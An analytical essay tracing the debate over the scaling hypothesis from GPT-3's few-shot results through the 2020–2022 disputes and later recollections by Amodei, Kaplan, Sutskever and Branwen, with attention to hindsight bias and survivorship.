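The best evidence of learning in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" was a task in which GPT-3 had to remove random symbols inserted between the letters of a word. It scored 8.3% with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with 100. Such strings are probably rare on the web, so the improvement may reflect learning from the examples. But the low score without examples may also mean that the instruction was unclear, which a single example would fix.

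The arithmetic scores suggest more clearly that the models used the examples to recognize the task rather than to learn addition. One solved sum is too little to learn addition from, but including one in the prompt raised the largest model's score on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% with one example and only 55.5% with fifty, although more examples should have helped if it had been learning addition from them.

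In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) showed that a well-worded prompt without examples could beat a few-shot prompt on GPT-3. They suggested that in such cases the few-shot examples help the model locate a task it has already learned.

janus reported a neat illustration in the comments on nostalgebraist's essay. GPT-3 had to sort lists of five whole numbers:

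| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain description of the task | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| Style of Python documentation, no examples | 76% |

The Python-style prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must already have had whatever ability it used. The result covers only one task, and janus gave no sample size, but the differences are large. In reply, nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had a general method for sorting. It might instead be averaging over compressed memories of programming tutorials, many of which print a short list before and after sorting. That would explain why its success depended so much on the style of the prompt.

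Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran a more systematic test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples evidently helped by showing the format, the kind of text to expect and the possible answers. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models learned those tasks from the examples, though it provides little evidence about tasks that are really new.

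Recognition can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-3 could only have got the meaning of "farduddle" from the prompt. janus thought people overused the idea of learning from prompts but still believed that GPT-3 did some of it, since it picks up facts about the characters when it continues a story. Recent work tends to combine the two explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* breaks some supposedly emergent abilities down into memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a stronger view from 2024, that many of these abilities merely result from in-context learning.

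The distinction matters for the older argument that people learn quickly because they build models from prior knowledge. If a system uses examples to find a stored skill, that isn't evidence that it can acquire a new one equally fast. The distinction matters less for the claim that scale helps, because larger models did better at both. On the symbol-removal task, with the same number of examples, GPT-3 scored 67.2%, the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3%, and the smallest model 0.1%.

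## The dispute over what GPT-3 showed, 2020 to 2022

Most people who argued about GPT-3 accepted its scores but disagreed about what they implied for larger models, especially about whether a further fall in loss would bring abilities that mattered. Gwern Branwen argued that it probably would. The blogger nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, replied that GPT-3 hadn't shown this. In 2022 most specialists in language processing still rejected a strong version of the scaling hypothesis, although several companies had by then built models at least as large as GPT-3.

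### Branwen's argument from prediction

*The Scaling Hypothesis* mainly argues that a model can't predict text extremely well without understanding what the text is about. Branwen described how a model improves during training. The figures below are only illustrative and come from Branwen's experience watching small recurrent networks train.

| Loss, in bits per character | What the model has learned |
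|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough for its sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

Early reductions in loss are large and easy, while later ones are tiny because the remaining mistakes are rare. A model might write that somebody is alive and, ten sentences later, that the same person is dead. Correcting such mistakes lowers the average loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, but a model has to keep track of who is alive to avoid them. On this view, the last reductions in loss come from hard cases that require logic, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives. Branwen compared these cases to the rare decisions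 in a person's life. Almost everyone can manage routine actions such as picking up a mug of tea, but one bad choice among millions can put somebody in prison.

Branwen had long found this argument too easy, and wrote that it "never struck me as convincing". Theorists already had algorithms that would be intelligent in principle if run on a computer larger than the universe. Perfect prediction might require intelligence, but training might never get a model close to perfect prediction. There might not be enough text in the world, or the networks might have to be absurdly large. Transformers might stop improving while they still performed poorly, or use up their capacity memorising facts.

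GPT-3 made the argument credible to Branwen for two reasons. The loss curve had not bent, although Branwen had expected it to. GPT-3 also did things nobody had trained it to do, such as arithmetic. Branwen suggested that a large network contains many competing sub-models. One that memorises sums is simple at first, but it would have to grow enormously to cover all the sums on the web, so training eventually favours one that computes them. This is a conjecture, and GPT-3's poor score on five-digit sums counts somewhat against it. Branwen blamed that score largely on the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens, and noted that adding commas markedly improved the score.

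The new abilities were more relevant to understanding than the curve was, but Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where they would appear. In a December 2020 note, Branwen added that almost no researcher would go on record about what a model with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would be able to do. Branwen meant this mainly as a criticism of the sceptics, but it also applies to believers, since they had no theory of which abilities would come next.

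### Whether GPT-3 halved the loss

Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, and asked what a further cut of about 30% would bring. The two figures appear to be in different units. The first comes from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on WebText, and log₂(10) is 3.32 bits. The second comes from a formula fitted to the GPT-3 family:

loss = 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) = 1.73

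Here 3,640 is GPT-3's training compute in petaflop/s-days. The result is almost certainly in nats, because OpenAI's January 2020 scaling law, which uses nats, gives 1.76 for the same compute.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's figures | 3.32 | 1.73 | 48% |
| Both in nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Both in bits | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |

Even the 25% is approximate, because the two losses are for different test texts.

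The mistake does little harm to Branwen's argument and may even help it. If a 25% cut in loss was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, then new abilities require a smaller cut than Branwen thought. Branwen's formula gives a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, a cut of 28%, so the next step would have been about as large as the last one, not much smaller. It would have required a much larger increase in compute, though, since GPT-3 had used only about a hundred times as much as GPT-2.

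In a footnote, Branwen also estimated how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. The few available comparisons suggested that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, and the formula implied that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Branwen called this extrapolation irresponsible, with good reason, since it extends a straight line more than six orders of magnitude beyond the largest model anyone had trained.

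### The case that GPT-3 was a disappointment

nostalgebraist (2020) published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* right after OpenAI's paper came out. The complaint was about the paper more than the model. GPT-2 had shown that a much larger transformer could do surprising things, and GPT-3 seemed to repeat the point with bigger numbers. OpenAI had concentrated on standard benchmarks, where GPT-3 often did worse than fine-tuned systems. It had barely tested invented words such as "farduddle", although linguists use similar tasks to study how children learn language and earlier models had found them hard.

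nostalgebraist made a more substantial case in the comments, after going through the few-shot results task by task:

- On many tasks the curve was mostly flat by 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3 remained well behind fine-tuned models. These included WiC, ANLI and at least five of the six reading comprehension tests.
- On a few, such as BoolQ, the results were so noisy that the benefit of more scale might be large or close to zero.
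- On others the trend was more encouraging. These included many of the translation tests, ARC and the arithmetic and word puzzles.

These differences were not visible in the average over all tasks, which rose steadily. nostalgebraist concluded that prompting with examples was not on course to reach human level on most tasks, and that people would always prefer fine-tuning in practice.

A commenter, dxu, replied that a flat curve could mean either that the architecture is unsuited to the task or that the model is still too small and might improve suddenly at a larger size. dxu listed eight tasks on which performance had stayed flat or noisy for several model sizes and then jumped or begun to climb. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw mostly noise. Each was probably right about some tasks. The jump in two-digit addition was too large to be noise, but the gain on ANLI was slight.

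Another reply, more damaging to the case, reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap to fine-tuned models on WiC just by writing better prompts. The flat curve for WiC had therefore reflected prompt quality as well as the model's ability, and the same could be true of the other flat curves.

Commentators also disagreed about what counts as a surprise. Daniel Kokotajlo saw GPT-3 as confirming a prediction from the GPT-2 paper, that scaling up the same architecture would bring more general abilities. nostalgebraist agreed that a known trend had continued, but was unimpressed. dxu objected that this reaction meant little because nostalgebraist had made no concrete forecast beforehand. The objection is fair, but it also applies to most of those who were impressed.

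One commenter did put numbers on the effect of GPT-3:

| Claim | Before GPT-3 | After GPT-3 | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models can be scaled up further | 60% | 90% | 6 |
| Some sort of transformative AI is within five years | 20% | 30% | 1.7 |

The commenter gave these figures tentatively and said the result had changed their gut feeling more than their probabilities. Still, few people at the time recorded how much GPT-3 had changed their views. For this commenter, GPT-3 was fairly strong evidence that scaling would keep working and weak evidence that scaling would soon transform the world.

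In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew some of the rhetoric, and admitted to having been too confident that large transformers are basically like small ones. nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, and wrote that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 "blindsided me".

### How far lower loss makes a model smarter

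In a draft from July 2021, published that November, nostalgebraist set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the limit set by the unpredictability of text.
3. A model at that limit would have a large share of all human abilities, because text contains the products of those abilities.
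4. Models become smarter quickly enough along the way for this to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. If a model needed ten times more compute to become noticeably smarter, the scaling curves would be very important. If it needed 100 orders of magnitude more, they would not. This is the same gap that had bothered Branwen before GPT-3. Branwen thought GPT-3 had closed it by being clearly smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had shown this.

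One reason was a comparison with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as fine-tuned BERT-Large. Either prompts had failed to reveal most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little. nostalgebraist wanted researchers to find out which by training the model, because training can reward a model for using whatever ability it has, much as an experimenter puts food at the end of a maze.

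nostalgebraist suspected that larger models mostly make existing abilities more reliable. The loss function penalises very bad predictions heavily, so a growing model improves first on whatever it does worst, and even a small one becomes passable at nearly everything. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters thought every American president was George Washington, while models with 3 billion understood the order. nostalgebraist replaced their questions with a list of presidents and dates. The smaller models often had the right name among their ten likeliest guesses, so they knew more about the order than their first answers had suggested.

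The evidence on this was mixed. An addendum to the post concedes that preliminary results from BIG-bench included two tasks on which performance improved smoothly and two on which it jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. In the same reply about how small errors compound over long tasks, janus wrote that someone looking at GPT-2 could easily have thought that language models would always lose track of objects, but that GPT-3 seldom did.

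Rohin Shah, who summarised AI alignment research for a newsletter, took a more measured view in 2020. He saw GPT-3 as a powerful demonstration of the older idea that training on sufficiently varied tasks could produce a general ability to adapt to new ones. But he found it odd that the model needed 50 examples to work out that it was supposed to add. Because larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score, he inferred that some kind of general reasoning was getting stronger, though he wanted to know how it worked inside the network.

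nostalgebraist had raised the same puzzle, asking what the fiftieth sum could tell a model that the first 49 had not. If the examples mainly show which task the user wants, as the arithmetic scores suggest, then Shah's measure, the number of examples a model needs, partly reflects how well it recognises a request, and is an uncertain guide to its reasoning.

### Form, meaning and cranberry juice

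Some sceptics thought benchmark scores were irrelevant. Bender and Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. They had written their paper before GPT-3 appeared, but it won an award at the field's main conference in July 2020, about six weeks after the model's release. They expected a good imitator to do well on text-only tests, at least most of the time, so no score on such a test could refute their argument.

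"Understanding" probably covers several things. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that text is obviously enough for understanding if the word refers to knowledge of structure, and obviously not enough if it refers to acting in the world, which also takes motor skills. The paper also questions the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, because an animal that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is.

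In a later reply, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can closely align the internal representations of a text model with those of an image model, although neither was trained to match the other. This suggests that text carries a good deal of information about how the things it describes are related. Bender and Koller could answer that somebody still has to supply the link between the two systems, and that this link is what they mean by meaning. But the finding weakens the suggestion that a text model contains nothing that could be linked.

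MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which Gary Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in August 2020, tested common sense more directly. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. They published six failures, including these:

| Situation in the prompt | What GPT-3 wrote next |
|---|---|
| Someone with a bad cold adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it | "You are now dead." |
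| A table is too wide for a doorway | The host cuts the door in half with a table saw |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | It keeps falling on the floor, and a man then founds a cremation association |

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but nothing about the world. GPT-3 failed in the same ways as GPT-2, which they took as evidence that adding data had helped only a little.

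GPT-3 was trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation is not always a sensible one. The cranberry prompt includes an absent-minded mistake, a drinker who can't smell anything and a great thirst, details that often come before a poisoning in a story. When Marcus and Davis rephrased the problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They reasonably answered that users can't know in advance which wording will work. This dependence on wording makes GPT-3 unreliable, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that GPT-3 had learned nothing about the world.

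As evidence about the scaling hypothesis, the tests have the same weakness as Marcus's earlier tests of GPT-2. Six selected failures don't give an error rate, and the article doesn't compare models of different sizes on the same prompts. In a reply, the education researcher Stephen Downes called the mistakes linguistic and pointed to ten times more data as the remedy. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten later discussed a better continuation of the lemonade prompt from a GPT model, in which cigarette ash makes the drink more bitter and the narrator pours it away. This is the kind of change Downes expected, though a single improved answer proves very little.

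### What other laboratories did

Branwen thought people's actions were more informative than their statements. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen noted that nobody had published a comparable model, or even one larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. This comparison excluded models that use only a small part of their parameters on each token, such as Google's GShard.

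Branwen attributed the delay to a lack of conviction at Google and DeepMind rather than to cost. Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 had cost about $5 million and that a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million. Both companies had the money, processors and staff. But DeepMind seemed to hold the weak version of the hypothesis, and Google's researchers seemed too focused on products. Branwen therefore thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

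Five months was too short a time to judge. A laboratory that GPT-3 had convinced in June would still have had to collect text, reserve thousands of processors, train a model and write up the results. By the spring of 2022 the picture was very different:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
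| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |

DeepMind had apparently started work on Gopher long before announcing it, so the lack of publications in October 2020 was poor evidence of what laboratories were planning. Branwen was wrong to expect so few to follow OpenAI, which suggests that GPT-3 was more persuasive inside large companies than it appeared from outside.

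These models are weaker evidence that their developers had come to believe in the scaling hypothesis. A company may build a large model to keep up with a competitor or to sell a service. Anyone who expects a larger model to be more useful than the last one has a reason to build it, and that is a much more modest belief than the scaling hypothesis. Meta presented OPT-175B as a way for outside researchers to study such systems, and the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, remained a critic of the scaling hypothesis.

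### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022. It reported the answers of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

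One statement in the survey was close to the strong scaling hypothesis: with the compute and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% would, the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted agreement. Two years after GPT-3, language researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues held this view. Michael and colleagues suggested that popular discussion of large models did not reflect what most of the field thought.

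Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. More than 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. Respondents most often named better formulation of problems and tasks as the most likely source of influential advances over the next ten years, though they expected their colleagues to name hardware and data.

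The sample was not fully representative. It covered about 5% of the eligible researchers, and 73% of the respondents worked in universities, which could not afford to train models like GPT-3. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Many respondents had also heard of the survey through Twitter. These biases could have moved the 17% in either direction, but they would have to be very large to turn it into a majority.

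The statement was also demanding, since anyone who expected scaling to solve nearly all problems, or to need one new technique along the way, should have disagreed with it. Many more respondents, 57%, agreed with a milder statement that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. On Bender and Koller's question, 51% said that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Respondents guessed on average that 49% would say so, which was close to the actual split.

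## What proponents later said had convinced them, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 scaling had made several of its early proponents famous, and interviewers began asking when they had first believed in it. Their answers don't always agree with one another or with documents from the time. Dario Amodei, for example, has at various times credited speech recognition, GPT-1 and GPT-2 with convincing him.

### Amodei's five accounts

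Amodei discussed the question with Patel in August 2023 and returned to Patel's podcast in February 2026. In between, he talked about it with the investor Anjney Midha in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), with Fortune magazine (2023), and with the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024).

| Interview | What he credited | How he described his belief |
|---|---|---|
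| Patel, August 2023 | Speech recognition, then GPT-1, which "solidified" his view | It formed gradually between 2014 and 2017 |
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | GPT-2: "the moment was actually GPT-2" | Scaling "just absolutely has to work" |
| Fortune, September 2023 | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | His group was "among the first believers" |
| Fridman, November 2024 | Speech recognition, then GPT-1 | He "really got conviction" between 2014 and 2017 |
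| Patel, February 2026 | The scaling he saw in 2019 | "This was a 50/50 thing" |

The dates mostly fit if Amodei was describing beliefs that formed one after another. Results in speech recognition suggested that bigger networks and more data help with one task. GPT-1 persuaded him that language was the right field to scale, because a model trained only to predict text needed little fine-tuning to do many other things. He told Patel it was "sort of halfway to everywhere". GPT-2 then attempted tasks without fine-tuning.

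The interviewers also asked Amodei different questions. Fortune had asked why he left OpenAI. Midha asked what had given the team confidence when it began publishing its first scaling experiments, towards the end of Amodei's five years there. GPT-1 came too early to be a natural answer to that question.

He seems to have become less impressed by GPT-1, though. In 2026 he told Patel that generalisation began only with GPT-2, when OpenAI trained on text from all over the web. This is compatible with his earlier account, since GPT-1 needed fine-tuning for its best results, but it makes it less obvious why GPT-1 would have convinced him.

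Amodei's accounts of how confident he was are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he recalled that he and his colleagues "really, really believed" that GPT-2 was the start of something amazing and that there was no limit to how far they could scale it. In 2026 he recalled thinking that he had seen something and giving it perhaps a 50% chance, which he considered much higher than anyone else would have given.

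He may have had two claims in mind, since someone can be nearly certain that a larger model will translate better and still doubt that scaling leads to general intelligence. He compared the 50% with his current 90% confidence that a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, so it seems to refer to something like the second claim. If both figures were about the same claim, the evidence since 2019 would have multiplied his odds by nine. Even so, "absolutely has to work" and "I wasn't sure" are odd descriptions of the same state of mind. The second is less flattering to him, which is some reason to believe it, but he doesn't appear to have published a probability in 2019 that would settle the matter.

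Some of these memories can be checked against the papers. Amodei told Midha that GPT-2's French was almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary, and the 2019 paper did report a score slightly below that of word-for-word substitution. His account of Baidu understates the early evidence. He told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and had only an informal sense that more data helped, but the Deep Speech 2 paper gives error rates for five amounts of training data.

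The story about house prices can't be checked in this way. Amodei told Patel that, around the transition from GPT-1 to GPT-2, he gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression. Regression means fitting a straight line to data:

price = a + b × floor area

In an example with invented numbers, if houses of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 square feet cost $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000, a straight line predicts $500,000 for one of 2,500 square feet. "Not great, but it does it," Amodei said of the model, adding that it had never seen that exact thing before. The GPT-2 paper reports no such test. Without an error rate, or a comparison with a trivial rule such as repeating the average price, nobody can tell whether the model had found the relationship or was writing plausible house prices. The result impressed Amodei, though, which shows that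 he was looking for general pattern-finding as well as fluent prose.

### GPT-3's Python and the doubts of 2020

Amodei was most surprised that GPT-3 could write Python. He told Midha that the conventional wisdom was that these models couldn't reason at all. GPT-3's programs were very simple, and it may have memorised many of them, but it could also combine the pieces for new situations in ways that probably didn't exist anywhere on the code-sharing site GitHub.

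OpenAI had also made no effort to collect code. When the team looked through the text it had scraped from the web, perhaps 0.1% to 1% was Python. If that share held for the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, the model had learned from 300 million to 3 billion tokens of Python. Amodei reasoned that if so little code and so little care gave these results, OpenAI could amplify the ability enormously by enlarging the model and adding more code, and after that, he said, "It's just a matter of time."

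Codex soon gave good support to the part of this inference about data, since further training on public code let it solve programming problems that GPT-3 could not. GPT-3 solved none of them, which also suggests that what Amodei saw in 2020 was, as he said, the beginning of an ability, and not yet a useful one. But his argument also relied on changing the mixture of training text to suit a task, which a supporter of the weak scaling hypothesis could recommend just as easily.

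Amodei also admitted to Patel that he "was not prescient" about what came next. When he first looked at GPT-3, he thought it had captured the essence of language, and he wasn't sure how much further anyone needed to scale it. He thought perhaps developers should give a model of that size as much reinforcement learning as it had received pretraining. He expected scaling to keep working but wondered whether it was "really the best path."

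This is probably his most reliable recollection, because it doesn't flatter him and documents from 2020 support it. The GPT-3 paper, which he co-wrote, expressed a similar doubt in its limitations section, and he was then also working on training models to summarise from human feedback. The recollection also changes how to read his remark to Fortune that there was "almost no end" to the gains from compute, because it means at least one of the first believers had wondered, shortly after GPT-3, whether to put further effort elsewhere.

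### What other proponents remember

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, told young founders in a talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (Kaplan, 2025), that he was sceptical of AI before he joined the field. Friends had told him it was becoming a big deal, but he didn't believe them because people had been working on it for 50 years. Everybody said that big data mattered, so as a physicist he then asked what he called the dumbest possible question: how big should the data be, and how much did it help? He said the resulting trends were "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy" and gave him and his colleagues "a lot of conviction" that AI would keep getting smarter.

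The comparison with physics is overstated, because the 2020 formulas later needed corrections. It also applies only to loss. Amodei told Patel that specific abilities were much harder to predict, and recalled wondering during the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 when models would be able to do arithmetic and write code.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's 2023 statement, gives a similar account from the company's founders as a group. It says that some of them noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, made the idea precise in 2019 with scaling laws, and then led the training of GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". Kaplan likewise said in Murphy's 2023 interview that the scaling laws had helped inspire GPT-3. This order matches the publication dates of the two papers, and by August 2020 Brown was explaining GPT-3's gains by scaling laws in a public talk. But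 these accounts come from close colleagues with a shared history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses would be.

In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation recorded around the end of 2024, the founders sound less certain about the early years. One recalls that making models bigger "kept on eerily working" on one project after another. Another says that from 2015 to 2017 there was some evidence that AI might be a big deal and a lot against it. He compares the founders to Enrico Fermi, who at first doubted that an atomic bomb was feasible. A third describes generating fake news articles with GPT-2 in an English airport and messaging Amodei that "this stuff actually works".

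In the same conversation, one founder calls training on human feedback "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because small models weren't smart enough to benefit from it. The papers hardly mention this motive. The claim has some support, since OpenAI tried such training on a version of GPT-2 in 2019, but it is probably an exaggeration. The GPT-3 paper justified the larger model by the prospect of better learning from examples in a prompt, and listed human feedback among the possible next steps.

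Jack Clark, another of the founders and a former journalist, is evidently the speaker who remembers drawing graphs of image recognition results in 2014 and failing to interest editors in them. He is also one of the few proponents to look back critically on their own side. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he marked GPT-2's fifth anniversary with what he called a "cold eyed reckoning" about "wild-eyed technologists" who had used the model to make "some very confident claims" about safety, policy and the future of the world.

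People further from the scaling work tend to name GPT-3 as the turning point. In a May 2024 remark that Willison quotes, Andrej Karpathy said that in about 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The GPT-3 paper showed him a system that got better at many practical tasks "if you only trained a bigger one". In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever gave a similar explanation for the field as a whole, saying that scaling laws and GPT-3 arrived and "suddenly everyone realized we should scale." He was describing how other people changed their minds, as he had been promising success from very big networks since 2014.

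Radford, who kept testing what GPT-1 could do, remembered being surprised by it, while people who worked on trends remember having their expectations confirmed.

### Branwen's three versions

Branwen's case is unusually easy to study because there are accounts from 2020, 2022 and 2024. In the latest, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen describes resisting the idea for years. Writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had argued since the last century that enough computing power would lead to the right algorithms, which Branwen considered magical thinking. Then neural networks spread to one use after another, with "another drop" every few days, and GPT-2's prompting and summarisation came as a shock. Branwen calls GPT-3 "the crucial test" because the paper should have been unimpressive if scaling was bogus, while much better results were guaranteed if it was true.

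Branwen remembers the sentiment neuron as part of GPT-1 and as a lesson about transformers, but OpenAI found it a year earlier in a recurrent network. The summaries that Branwen found striking were poor, although the prompt did have an effect.

The "crucial test" account deserves more suspicion because it presents GPT-3 as a decisive test. In 2020 *The Scaling Hypothesis* said that GPT-3's lack of diminishing returns had come "to the surprise of most (including myself)". Branwen could have regarded GPT-3 as a fair test beforehand and expected scaling to fail it, in which case both accounts are true. But nobody seems to have written down in advance what would count as passing, and "unimpressive" is not a measurable standard. Branwen recalls opening the paper and being convinced by its chart of few-shot learning, then finding that people on Twitter had judged it by a different standard and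 taken it as proof that scaling worked badly, because GPT-3 hadn't beaten the best specialised systems.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the 2022 account, is partly about how people rewrite their past views in this way. Branwen wrote that most people first reacted to GPT-3 with scorn, that within half a year researchers were explaining how they had "predicted it all along", and that by 2022 they found it boringly obvious that larger models do better. The passage is satirical and exaggerates the early consensus. However, Branwen also claimed that scaling was still a minority view and that many of its opponents wrongly thought they were the minority. The survey of language researchers from the same summer supports this. Few respondents accepted a strong version of the hypothesis, and respondents overall greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues did.

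Branwen also made forecasts for the following two years, and later added notes in brackets without deleting the originals:

| Forecast in 2022 | Branwen's later note |
|---|---|
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | "The most important wrong prediction", because of ChatGPT |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and got sued |
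| Neural networks will take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely true |
| The largest vision models will resist deliberately misleading images without special methods | Not yet proven in 2025 |
| Models will learn continually when trained online | Supported by research, but not used in practice |

Readers can see here what Branwen got wrong, whereas the interviews rarely reveal the speakers' mistakes. The worst mistake was about how companies and the public would behave, which believing in scaling did not help predict. Branwen also took the Chinchilla result to mean that parameter counts would stop growing after Google's PaLM, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token. Branwen still wrote that scaling was continuing, since by 2022 the word no longer mainly meant making networks larger.

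### Hindsight, money and missing witnesses

People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it and to forget the alternatives they took seriously. Amodei's admission about 2020 shows that such alternatives existed. He also told Fridman that when he first heard the experts' objections, he thought he was probably wrong.

Most of these speakers also had a financial interest in persuading others that scaling would continue. Midha recalled Amodei phoning about Anthropic before it existed and asking for $500 million. In the same conversation Amodei forecast that the most expensive models would cost about $1 billion to train in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025, sums that investors would provide only if they expected scaling to continue. Fortune published its interview the same week Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Kaplan advised his audience of founders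 to build products that didn't quite work yet, saying a later version of Anthropic's Claude would fix them. Branwen had no company, but the 2024 interview ended with an appeal that raised a six-figure sum in donations. The speakers therefore had a reason to describe their early belief as foresight rather than a guess that turned out to be right, though this doesn't make their accounts false.

The most serious gap is that interviewers seek out people whose bets succeeded. Suppose that in 2015 a hundred researchers each became convinced of one of ten ideas, ten researchers to each, and one idea turned out to be right. Ten years later, the ten who chose it give interviews and truthfully describe their early conviction. Their interviews would be the same whether they had read the evidence well or been lucky. To tell which, one would need to hear from the other ninety, and also from people who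 bet on scaling something up and saw it fail.

Amodei partly concedes this. He called his start at Baidu "beginner's luck", and said of his fixation on scaling that "it may just have been random". In *Building Anthropic*, one of the founders defends betting against the consensus even if such bets are right only half the time. That may be a good policy for founding a company, where one success can make up for many failures, but a scientific claim should meet a much higher standard.

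For these reasons, the interviews are better evidence of what the speakers noticed than of how strong the case was. They show that rough, unpublished experiments mattered, and that people could find encouragement in a task the model failed. Amodei told Midha that some people looked at GPT-2 and saw "a bot that translates really badly", while his team, which had the same scores, saw the beginning of something.

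### What counts as scaling now

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis from his old memo on compute, and that pretraining and reinforcement learning were both examples of it. In reinforcement learning, the newer kind of training, a model attempts a task such as a competition maths problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Amodei said that Anthropic and other companies see log-linear gains from longer training, the pattern OpenAI had claimed for larger versions of GPT-2.

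In his 2025 talk, Kaplan gave an older example. About four years earlier, the researcher Andy Jones, working alone with perhaps a single graphics processor, had trained programs to play the board game Hex. Their Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, rose in straight lines as training compute grew. Kaplan thinks the field was slow to notice.

Sutskever describes the same spending differently. In November 2025 he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said that research was now returning, "just with big computers". Pretraining text is finite. Citing what people write on Twitter, he said that companies reportedly use more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but that models learn relatively little from each long attempt at a problem. "I wouldn't even call it scaling," he said. He doubted that a further hundredfold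 increase in scale would transform everything. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Sutskever runs a company that promotes itself on its research, so his view suits his interests as much as Amodei's does.

Sutskever and Amodei disagree partly about a word, but more substantially about generalisation. Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student and generalise far worse than people. Amodei's answer, in effect, is that reinforcement learning is still at the GPT-1 stage, and that models will generalise once it covers enough kinds of task. Patel raised an objection,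 which he attributed to Rich Sutton, that a system with a true ability to learn wouldn't need special training environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei accepted that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words when people don't, but guessed that this may not matter. He suggested that pretraining plays part of the role that evolution played for the human brain.

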